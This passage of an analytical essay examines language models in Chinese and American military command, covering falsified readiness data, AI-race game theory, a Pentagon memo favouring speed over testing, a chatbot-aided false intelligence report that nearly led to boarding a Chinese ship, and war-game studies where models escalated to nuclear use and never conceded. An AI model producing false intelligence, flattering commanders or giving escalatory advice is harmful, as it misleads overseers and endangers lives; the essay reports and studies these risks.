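The claim that the PLA can simply order its staffs to use a model has the least evidence. No such order to all headquarters is public, and the thousands of small, separate procurement requests look more like units experimenting on their own. Even if the PLA issued such an order, a unit that fabricates training results could also fabricate a record of consulting the model. The Pentagon can also push software from the top, as the rapid spread of GenAI.mil showed.

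If Chinese staffs did use good models, weaker officers might gain more than strong ones. Suppose a model raises the share of flaws a poor staff finds in its plans from 50 to 70 percent, and a good staff's share from 75 to 80 percent. The poor staff gains four times as much but still finds fewer flaws. No public test has checked whether PLA staffs would follow this pattern. The Chinese assistant for battalion commanders was tested against five experienced experts, not the kind of officers criticized in the slogans.

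### What might hold the PLA back

Bresnick and colleagues point out that the PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of the data sets that military AI needs. Wang and colleagues found Chinese researchers also complaining that real-world data was scarce and badly integrated, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. The researchers' remedies include collecting more data in exercises, generating artificial data and designing methods that need fewer examples.

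A model needs no record of combat to summarise today's reports or put an order into the proper format, but it does need evidence to predict how an American brigade will react to a feint. The National Bureau of Asian Research describes Chinese plans for simulations that would train inexperienced troops and also supply data for a future "command brain". The risk is that officers and the model would learn from the same guesses. If the programmers wrongly assume that the Americans will retreat after losing a carrier, officers will expect a retreat and the model will predict one, so the model will seem to confirm what the officers already believe.

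False reports are a separate problem, and Jaehwan Lim's study is most useful on this point. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report good news. If a brigade claims that 90 of its 100 vehicles work when only 60 do, a planning model will include 30 vehicles that don't work in its plan. Staff planning depends heavily on human reports about readiness, supplies and personnel, so it is more exposed to this problem than software that relies on cameras or sonar, whose readings don't affect anyone's career.

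Falsification in the Chinese military is well established, since the Central Military Commission issued rules at the end of 2025 against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* mentioned fabricated data six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Yet Jaehwan Lim found no article linking officers' political reasons for lying to the data that military AI would use.

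Jaehwan Lim offers two explanations for why PLA writers do not make this connection. Editors may consider it unprintable, because making it would mean blaming Xi's purges, or the writers may not have noticed it. The first seems much more likely, given how much they write about each half of the problem. Lim also argues that an army cannot work on a problem in the press if it cannot name it there. But the PLA could discuss it in classified papers, and a model might help by comparing a unit's claims with its fuel use and orders for spare parts. It could flag a brigade that reports 90 working vehicles but buys fuel for only 60, though somebody would still have to report that finding up the chain of command.

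The PLA may also lack officers who can recognise bad advice, and its own writers worry about this. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that the quality of the users determines whether intelligentized operations succeed, and that users must ask suitable questions and know the models' limits. Other authors want standard courses and a library of worked examples. Wang and colleagues also found warnings about errors that users overlook because no human would make them. These writings show that the PLA recognises a shortage of skill, but not that its officers catch fewer machine errors than American officers do, because nobody has published a count for either.

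An officer who spots an error must then be willing to say so. *The People's Liberation Army* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, says Xi blames poor leadership on insufficient political education and prescribes more of it. ASPI expects this to produce a force that cannot give its political leaders frank military advice. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) says subordinates already filter intelligence to suit their leaders. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* is more cautious, saying that centralised decision-making "may inhibit" the PLA's use of AI advice.

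A model might make disagreement easier, because fear for a career doesn't affect its estimates and a nervous major can attribute an unwelcome one to the software. This would work only if the developers had reduced the model's tendency to flatter and the general did not keep asking until he got an answer he liked. The model could also make disagreement harder. If Beijing has ordered headquarters to use a system, a major who wrongly overrules it has ignored official advice, when following it would have given him an excuse. But the rule that commanders bear full responsibility might lead a cautious commander to ignore the model altogether.

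Of these four obstacles, false reporting has the strongest evidence, followed closely by the shortage of combat data. Reluctance to contradict superiors is plausible and consistent with the purges, but no public account describes PLA staff noticing a model's mistake and keeping quiet.

### American experience of weaker enemies

US forces have fought often since 1979, but mostly against insurgents and smaller powers such as Iraq and Iran. Jones and colleagues, whose study is about Chinese weaknesses, expect every military, including the American one, to struggle in a war between major powers.

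Experience from the war with Iran could mislead American staffs and their models in similar ways. Transportation Command's summarising tools depended on working networks in that war. An officer who learned to trust them in 2026 may assume that connections will hold, although the PLA would try to cut them in the first hour. A planning model trained on records of the same war would learn from cases in which tankers nearly always came back and bases stayed open. For planning against China, those records might be worse than no data, because a staff without data knows that its plans are guesses.

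American officers still have experience that transfers to a bigger war. They have had to change failing plans with lives at stake, and many have had the authority to do so without asking. It is reasonable to expect this to help them reject bad advice from a machine, but that has not been shown. Some evidence suggests they may still miss a model's mistakes. The Marine Corps students who relied more on models for unfamiliar subjects were least able to catch mistakes in those subjects, and few GenAI.mil users had signed up for training by June 2026.

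Bresnick and colleagues worry about Chinese overreliance on decision aids, but they also see an "urgent need" to teach US operators the strengths and weaknesses of these tools. The American rule that AI must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" has the same limitation as *PLA Daily*'s insistence on the commander's authority, because a headquarters can comply with either by having an officer click "approve".

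## Whether belief in a race speeds adoption and lowers caution

How much time commanders think they have affects how carefully their staffs check a model's plan. Race framing suggests they have very little, because it describes military AI as a contest that one side must win and in which delay means defeat. Generals who accept this framing may field planning tools sooner and test them less, and generals on the other side may then do the same.

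### Why two cautious countries might both rush

Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, takes the definition from Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. In a simple game that illustrates the dilemma, two countries each have a new planning tool. Each can show restraint by waiting until the tool has passed its tests, or race by fielding it at once. The numbers are the values a country places on each outcome.

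| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country shows restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint, worth 4 to each, because they get tools that work and neither falls behind. Racing while the other waits is worth 3, racing when both race is worth 2, and waiting while the other races is the worst outcome, worth 0. If p is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if p is more than two-thirds.

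Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 4 if both wait and 2 if both race, while if only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A government that sees a 75 percent chance that its rival will wait expects 3 from waiting and 2.75 from racing, so it waits. Then it learns that the rival's headquarters are installing language models. If such news is twice as likely from a rival that is racing as from one that is waiting, the estimate falls to 60 percent. The government now expects 2.4 from waiting and 2.6 from racing, so it races. A false report that people believe, such as the newspaper story linking Baidu to the PLA, has the same effect as a true one. The rival then sees the response and lowers its own estimate, and the two countries may end up with 2 each instead of 4.

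The values in the table are also beliefs. If a government values racing alone at 5, more than mutual restraint, it does better by racing whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival to wait gives it no reason to wait too. If it thinks waiting while the rival races would do only moderate harm, and values that outcome at 1 instead of 0, it needs to be only 50 percent sure that the rival will wait. Claims about how much a lead is worth can therefore change policy as much as claims about who leads.

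Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that a state is sometimes right to compete even if its rival responds. In the game, competing is the right choice even then whenever p is below two-thirds.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not, everyone suffers a disaster.

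A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader has a safety level of s and is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These values are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can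 choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
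|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Such a team has to choose one safety level for all situations, and cutting it adds risk even in contests the team would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a much stronger reason to cut safety. In the third row, however, where enmity is low and capability counts for less, risk is lower when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own.

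A later model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* helps explain this mixed result. In the model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart, and the contest becomes more dangerous when they discover they are close. By this logic, an estimate that China is five months behind is much more likely to make Washington hurry than proof of a five-year gap.

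### Why the prize in command support is smaller

Belief in a race should be less dangerous with planning tools than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the first team to finish takes everything. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. But a planning tool brings modest gains each time a staff uses it, and an army that gets one a year late still benefits.

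*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which a player who wins safely gets 1 and one who loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. In the paper's main case, racing is safe 85 percent of the time. If a disaster is worth 0, racing is worth 0.85 even to a player who is certain to win, so that player would rather lose safely whenever W is less than 0.15. W could easily be that small for software that saves a headquarters a few hours, but this is less likely for an AI that would let its owner dominate the world, which is the prize in most writing about an AI race.

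The 2013 model also differs from military planning because a team in the model improves its score by giving up safety. A planning tool that counts the same tank company twice is a worse tool, and the army that uses it will probably suffer first. Generals therefore have a selfish reason to test their tools, and they can withdraw a bad one, which nobody can do in the model. A false assessment can still harm the other side if it leads to an attack.

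Secrecy about how headquarters use language models could make testers more patient, since ignorance is safest in the model, but it could also make leaders more overconfident. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles, so two governments may judge the balance of power differently and go to war with each expecting to win.

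### An American order that gives the race as its reason

The best evidence that race framing changes conduct is a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) published as its AI strategy. In it, Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Specific orders followed these statements.

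| Order | Timing |
|---|---|
| Put the latest commercial models into use | Within 30 days of public release |
| Show first results from seven leading projects, including Agent Network and GenAI.mil | Within six months |
| Appoint someone in each service and combatant command to lead AI integration | Within 30 days |
| Justify any refusal to share data with the Pentagon's AI office | Within seven days |
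| Waive requirements that no law imposes, or refer obstacles to higher officials | Monthly meetings of a "Barrier Removal Board" |

In a memo, Hegseth told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI now face a funding review. The memo calls the contest an "AI arms race" but refers only to "adversaries", without naming China.

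The 30-day rule could affect staffs most. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every 60 days, the Pentagon installs it 30 days after release, and a thorough test takes 50 days from release. Staffs would then use an untested model for 20 of every 60 days. If the test took 90 days, they would never use a tested model, because the Pentagon would install the next one on the day the test ended. The department could avoid this by testing models before release or by keeping the old model for important work, and the memo does not forbid either.

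The Pentagon announced Agent Network, its project for planning and targeting agents, in June, the month before the six-month deadline of 9 July. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, but there is no public evidence that any test of a planning tool was skipped because of it.

In an older case, the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development and killed 30 American service members. According to Scharre, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme manager admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. Because the deadline concerned money rather than a foreign rival, the case shows that deadlines can reduce testing, but not that race framing does. In the memo, however, Hegseth gives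 the race as a reason for deadlines, so race framing could reduce testing in the same way.

Critics have exaggerated the memo's disregard for results. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* contends that the Pentagon measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. Hegseth ordered measures of "mission impact" as well as of speed and use, and wanted funding to depend mainly on these results. The criticism about reliability is fairer, since a tool can have a large impact and still be wrong too often.

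The race is also unlikely to be Hegseth's only motive. The same memo contains the "any lawful use" rule that led to the dispute with Anthropic, and a department that cared only about speed would hardly have removed a model its staffs were already using. Talk of a race also helps officials push a slow bureaucracy to move faster. Scharre noted in 2021 that officials trying to speed up adoption may be reluctant to describe the technology as immature. Hegseth may therefore have meant some of his language more for the Pentagon's own lawyers and testers than for Beijing.

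### Selling decision advantage

US military thinking increasingly treats faster decisions as a way to win. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, published by the National Defense University, expects differences in decision-making ability and speed to prove "decisive". Annett also observes that this emphasis makes agreement on international norms seem less important. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Admiral Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, has said AI tools can achieve "decision superiority".

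Companies use the same idea to sell software. On 8 January 2026, the day before Hegseth signed the memo, Tadross and Jonker (2026) argued for agents in *Securing America’s Decision Advantage* on behalf of Scale AI, the main contractor for Thunderforge. They liken an army that uses agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. They also warn that America's window to secure this advantage "is closing" because China is organising around "command brains".

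The chess comparison leaves out the time it takes to move an army. Suppose a staff needs two days to plan an operation and its troops need six days to carry it out. If agents make planning three times as fast, the whole operation takes about six and two-thirds days instead of eight. The army then completes six operations for every five by an opponent that still takes eight days, rather than three for every one. The advantage would be much larger in air defence, where acting takes minutes, than in moving a division across an ocean.

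The warning about China is even weaker, because the National Bureau of Asian Research found that Chinese researchers regard AI-enabled command as a distant prospect. Tadross and Jonker are therefore citing a Chinese ambition as a reason to hurry. To their credit, they say in substance that speed is useless without trust, and they want the Pentagon to separate proven tools from promising ones. But they also want commanders to supervise the system instead of reviewing every piece of data, which would leave fewer chances to catch a mistake.

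Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces such appeals back to 2017. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In January 2025 Wang, whose company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

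The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, or by about 31 percent a year. The request slightly more than doubled, while a national commission had called in 2021 for a fivefold increase. The evidence that lobbying caused the increase is mostly its timing. AI also improved a great deal in those years, and the Pentagon might have asked for more money without any warning about China.

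### How Beijing talks about the contest

In his clearest recent statement, at a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the gradual creation of an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). He also demanded "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". Xinhua's account does not mention the United States, a race or any new deadline for AI, though Xi repeated the PLA's existing goals for 2027.

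Xi's words carry great weight in the PLA, and officers may take "more" as a stronger instruction than "gradually". But the speech does not change any public budget or safety rule, so it is a statement of intent. The call for rigorous testing also doesn't prove that Chinese testers have more time than American ones. The speech is hard to compare with Hegseth's orders to his department, because Xinhua published a summary for the public and the PLA's own orders are secret.

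Military writers are more open about competition. In the article on algorithms that Syzov summarised, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian wants the PLA to use AI to outpace its opponent in understanding the situation, making command decisions and conducting psychological warfare. *PLA Daily*'s call for faster integration after the war with Iran is the closest Chinese equivalent to Scale AI's warning about command brains, but *PLA Daily* was responding to systems that US forces had already used in a war.

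Chinese diplomats reject the idea that China's AI progress is a threat. When a reporter asked on 14 September 2026 about American AI companies that describe this progress as dangerous, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that spreading such stories served nobody's interests (China.com, 2026). Other Chinese commentators sound more like American officials. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, accused the United States of "weaponising and militarising AI" and said China would never allow any country to achieve dominance, according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao does not set policy, so American officials would be overstating his remark if they quoted it as China's position.

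Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told Sacks that the plan's opening line, which declares a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, as related by Transformer, and it concerns civilian AI more than the PLA. It still fits what the security dilemma predicts, because American language weakened the position of people in China who favoured restraint.

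### The case against calling it a race

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of a real race from those of talking about one. They warned that a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and governance and make conflict more likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a US-Chinese race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

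Scharre's narrower objection is that military spending on AI is too small to amount to an arms race. The definition he uses requires two rivals whose total military spending grows abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year instead of the usual 4 or 5. In 2020, one estimate put Pentagon spending on AI research at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" over which military organisation can put the technology to use. That description fits command support well, since both sides can get good models.

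The 2020 spending estimate is out of date. The Pentagon's 2027 request for computing alone is close to $30 billion, six times that estimate, although the two figures cover different things. Comparable Chinese figures are not public. Even very fast growth in AI spending would not meet Scharre's definition of an arms race unless it pushed up the whole defence budget. But his main argument is that belief in a race can lead armies to skip tests, whether or not spending meets that definition.

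Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that there is no finish line and that knowledge leaks to competitors. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's o1, partly because o1 had shown that reasoning models worked. Faster development by one side can therefore speed up the other. This argument is strong for building models but weaker for using them in military headquarters. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads last longer where they depend on factories and on skills that people learn by doing, as with stealth aircraft. An orderly supply database and a staff that knows when to distrust its software are likewise harder to copy than a published method.

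Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how rushing reduces safety even if nobody deliberately skips a test. In their account, developers are safe only while the most capable system they can handle safely, their "safety range", exceeds the most capable system they have built or deployed. Racing leaves less time for safety research at each stage. In a headquarters, the safety range might be the longest plan that officers can check properly. If they can check 50 pages and a new language model produces a 200-page plan, the staff has exceeded its safety range without breaking a rule.

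Several of these critics work together, so the number of publications overstates the number of independent judgements. ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote with Rendall. Much of the critics' best evidence also concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Transformer notes that China's main plan for using AI across its economy never mentions AGI, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build anything more advanced than AGI. But a country can ignore AGI and still compete hard to build better military planning tools. The PLA's doctrine of intelligentized warfare and its thousands of procurement requests show that it wants such tools.

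### The case for moving fast

Supporters of faster adoption point to competition with China. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued that a decisive advantage could matter so much that the United States should not wait for proper legislation. The other team replied that winning a race is not a strategy. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* argues that delay weakens a country's ability to deter its enemies. If Beijing came to believe that its military staffs could plan and react much faster than American ones, it might see a chance to attack Taiwan and win before US forces could respond.

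The argument for fast adoption does not depend on China being ahead today. Building data systems and training officers takes years, so a country that waits for proof of a Chinese lead may wait too long. Slow adoption can also get people killed. If a tool can warn commanders about minefields, testing it for another year could lead to more deaths than its errors would have caused.

An American lead in these tools would deter Beijing only if Beijing noticed it and thought it would decide a war. Ships and missiles deter partly because an enemy can count them, but an enemy can't see a planning agent on a classified network. The United States can therefore gain deterrence from such tools only by advertising them, and advertising them persuades a rival that the race is on. Deterrence also depends on the tools working. If American planners secretly distrust an untested agent, announcing it may impress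 Beijing without helping in a war.

The case for speed is therefore strongest for routine tools that staffs can check easily, such as summaries of aircraft movements. Waiting is a real disadvantage there, and mistakes are easy to correct. The case is much weaker for agents that recommend when to attack. Hegseth's 30-day rule does not distinguish between the two kinds of tool.

Countries can compete and still agree on limits. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither government has explained how it will do this, so the agreement has not yet been shown to slow adoption.

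### Do "China leads" and "China lags" have different effects?

In Washington, people usually call for faster adoption whether they say China is ahead or behind. Wang argued for it by citing China's supposed advantage in spending. Hegseth's memo instead says that US forces must "build on" their lead, and the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promises to "extend" it. Trump has also said that the United States is leading China and will continue to lead.

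American leaders want to accelerate whether they believe the United States is ahead or behind, so their policy on speed seems to depend less on who is ahead than on the belief that there is a contest at all. The 2013 model predicts instead that a competitor with a comfortable lead will use some of it for safety. Hegseth may expect the American lead to disappear quickly, or may value widening it for its own sake. In either case, proof that the PLA lags would probably not persuade the Pentagon to spend more time on testing.

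The two claims differ more in what they imply about chips and foreign models, as the recommendations of the US-China commission and the House chairmen showed. Advocates can usually find a measure that supports their position. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that there are so many statistics that selective use of them can support any conclusion, though it says the data on the whole point to a US lead.

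Believing that China lags could make Beijing either more cautious or more aggressive. In the formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivalry is moderate or the country is not very capable. That restraint can break down when the rivals are highly hostile. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group warns that American controls could leave "a cornered China" looking for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Neither work examines planning software in particular, and China seems unlikely to risk a war over that alone. A broad American lead in AI that included better command tools would be a more serious worry.

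News about capability is also a poor guide to whether the rival will wait, which is the question in the security dilemma game. If the PLA has few planning agents, it may be testing them patiently, or it may be rushing and failing. American officials should trust China more only in the first case, but the two cases look the same from outside.

Information about testing would be more useful. Scharre recommends that governments show rivals how they test military AI and spend visibly on testing it well, because spending is harder to fake than a promise. In the game, a government that raised its rival's estimate from 60 to 70 percent this way would make restraint the rival's better choice, without revealing any plans. Hegseth's public memo probably has the opposite effect, since PLA planners can read in it that the Pentagon considers some of its own testing an obstacle.

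## How language models in command could make a crisis escalate

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly placed nuclear weapons components on board. An analyst had prepared the report with help from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. No other publicly known error by a language model seems to have come as close to causing a clash between the two countries.

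Armed troops were planning to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials then found the mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). That is one person's judgement, and Beijing might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. It is unclear what the ship was really carrying, or whether the analyst would have made the same mistake without a chatbot.

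People were involved throughout. An analyst wrote the report, others circulated it, and planners acted on it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the model misled US forces while under direct human supervision. Human checking worked, but only after the operation was under way.

### A Taiwan crisis, step by step

A similar error would be more dangerous near Taiwan, where US and Chinese forces would be watching each other at close range. In a hypothetical crisis, China surrounds the island with warships for an exercise. The US Pacific Command and the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, both use language models to summarise intelligence and draft options.

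On the third day, satellites show the PLA loading landing ships. The American staff used to need until the next morning to prepare options, but its AI agents now produce three within an hour. On its own, this gives the admiral more time to think, because faster software in Hawaii doesn't make the landing ships sail sooner. The extra time disappears if the admiral assumes the Chinese general also has a plan within the hour and may act on it. How long the admiral feels able to wait therefore depends on how fast the admiral believes the Chinese can act, and a sales pitch about Chinese "command brains" could shorten the wait as much as real Chinese software.

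The model's three options are to fly more patrols, send an aircraft carrier towards the strait, or load bombers on Guam with anti-ship missiles. None of them involves waiting a day and asking Beijing about the landing ships, perhaps because the staff asked for military courses of action and the model was trained on manuals about winning battles. People often choose the middle of three options because it seems moderate, which here means sending the carrier. If the options had been to wait, telephone Beijing or fly more patrols, the same habit would have led them to choose the phone call.

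The staff also wants the bombers ready in case the carrier needs them, and asks an AI agent to schedule the work. The agent finds a gap in the timetable and puts a fuel delivery, a missile delivery and the clearing of hospital beds on the same night. An experienced officer might have noticed that together these look like preparations for an attack. A model at the Eastern Theater Command compares them with past American campaigns and reports that they do. Chinese analysts can see the fuel trucks but not the timetable, so they conclude that the timing is deliberate. The PLA moves its missile launchers to firing positions as a precaution, and an American summary counts one brigade of them twice.

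By now the Chinese general fears losing the launchers before they can fire. Suppose the general rates peace at 0, a war that China starts at −60, and a war in which the Americans strike first at −100. Holding fire is better if the chance of an American attack is below 60 percent. If the general comes to believe that faster American staffs could find and destroy most of the launchers within minutes, he or she might rate being struck first at −150, and the threshold would fall to 40 percent. A general who thinks an attack is 50 percent likely would have held fire before but would now shoot, even though the Americans' intentions haven't changed. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

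A war that began this way could also become nuclear by accident. Some Chinese missile brigades can fire either conventional or nuclear warheads, so an American strike meant to stop conventional missiles could destroy nuclear ones. Beijing might then conclude that the United States was trying to disarm it.

Staffs could interrupt this sequence at many points, for instance by asking why the hospital beds have to be empty that night. Time pressure, forceful advice, misreading and fear for the launchers aren't independent of one another, because hurried staffs check less and frightened staffs read more into coincidences. If they were independent and each had a one-in-five chance of arising, all four would occur in one crisis in 625. If instead time pressure had a one-in-five chance and each of the other three then had an even chance of following, all four would occur in one crisis in 40.

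### What Chinese researchers fear

Chinese military researchers have written openly about their fear of losing forces to a faster opponent. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review, published on 23 November 2026, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The researchers worry that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing, wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

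This shows what two Chinese researchers think the United States could do, but not that US forces have or want such a system. Washington has said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A person can speak about 225 words in ninety seconds, so a president who decided that quickly would do little more than approve a recommendation. The figure is more plausible if it covers only the staff work, such as merging warning reports and finding the prepared options.

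The researchers may also have overstated the danger, since a frightening American capability helps justify funding for Chinese research. A journalist who reads 100 studies also tends to quote the most striking lines. Still, even a mistaken belief can affect what China does if its commanders share it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that these risks are a major concern in Beijing, and Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said that Beijing thinks AI will make its missiles much less likely to survive an attack.

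Better tracking of China's nuclear weapons would alarm Beijing because it could help an American first strike destroy more of them. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If a first strike destroyed 90 percent of them, 62 would survive. If better tracking raised that share to 98 percent, only 12 would survive, and China would need 3,100 warheads to have 62 left. This assumes all warheads are equally easy to find, although those on submarines at sea are much harder to find than those in silos. Forecasters widely expect China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. It has also built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and is testing AI that would help its missiles get past American defences.

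China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. If it fears losing its missiles, it is therefore more likely to launch on warning than to strike without provocation. Launching on warning means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, which leaves very little time to discover that the warning is false.

Language models play only a small part in these fears. Satellites, radar and image-recognition software find missiles, and a language model mainly speeds up the staff work that follows. But Chinese analysts cannot easily tell these two roles apart from outside. The Pentagon advertises agents that give commanders target options "within seconds". It doesn't say that those targets include Chinese nuclear missiles, but a cautious PLA planner would probably allow for the possibility.

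### What the simulated crises found

Researchers have tested the tendency towards force by putting language models into imaginary crises. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five models control eight invented countries in simulations lasting 14 turns. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the escalation as sudden, with no reliable pattern. Rivera's experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better.

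Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same imagined US-China crisis, with no nuclear options, to language models and to 214 national security experts. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and changed significantly with the scenario. Later accounts sometimes omit the "can be". This is the early result most relevant to a Taiwan crisis, but the models used are now several generations old.

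In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much longer test, in which three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models in words, without numbers to show which was more severe.

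Each model played 12 games against the other two and one against a copy of itself, so it acted as a leader 14 times.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both after simulated accidents |

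These rates are very high by historical standards, though the first column may overstate nuclear use. Payne's scale ranks a threat to strike the enemy's homeland above the use of a tactical weapon, so a model that only made the threat would count in both columns. The games also gave the models something to win, with no real lives at stake. No human players took part, so the results do not show that the models were more warlike than people would have been in the same game.

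Two findings do not depend on a comparison with people. First, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Second, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline, but in only one of six in games without one. If the appearances were independent, chance would produce such a lopsided split only about three times in 1,000, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

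Payne's deadlines set the turn on which a game would end and did not reduce the models' time to think, so they are poor evidence about a president with 90 seconds to decide. They are better evidence about the danger that arises when one side thinks it is about to lose its chance to act. If a PLA staff expected US reinforcements the next day, for example, its language model might give more aggressive advice.

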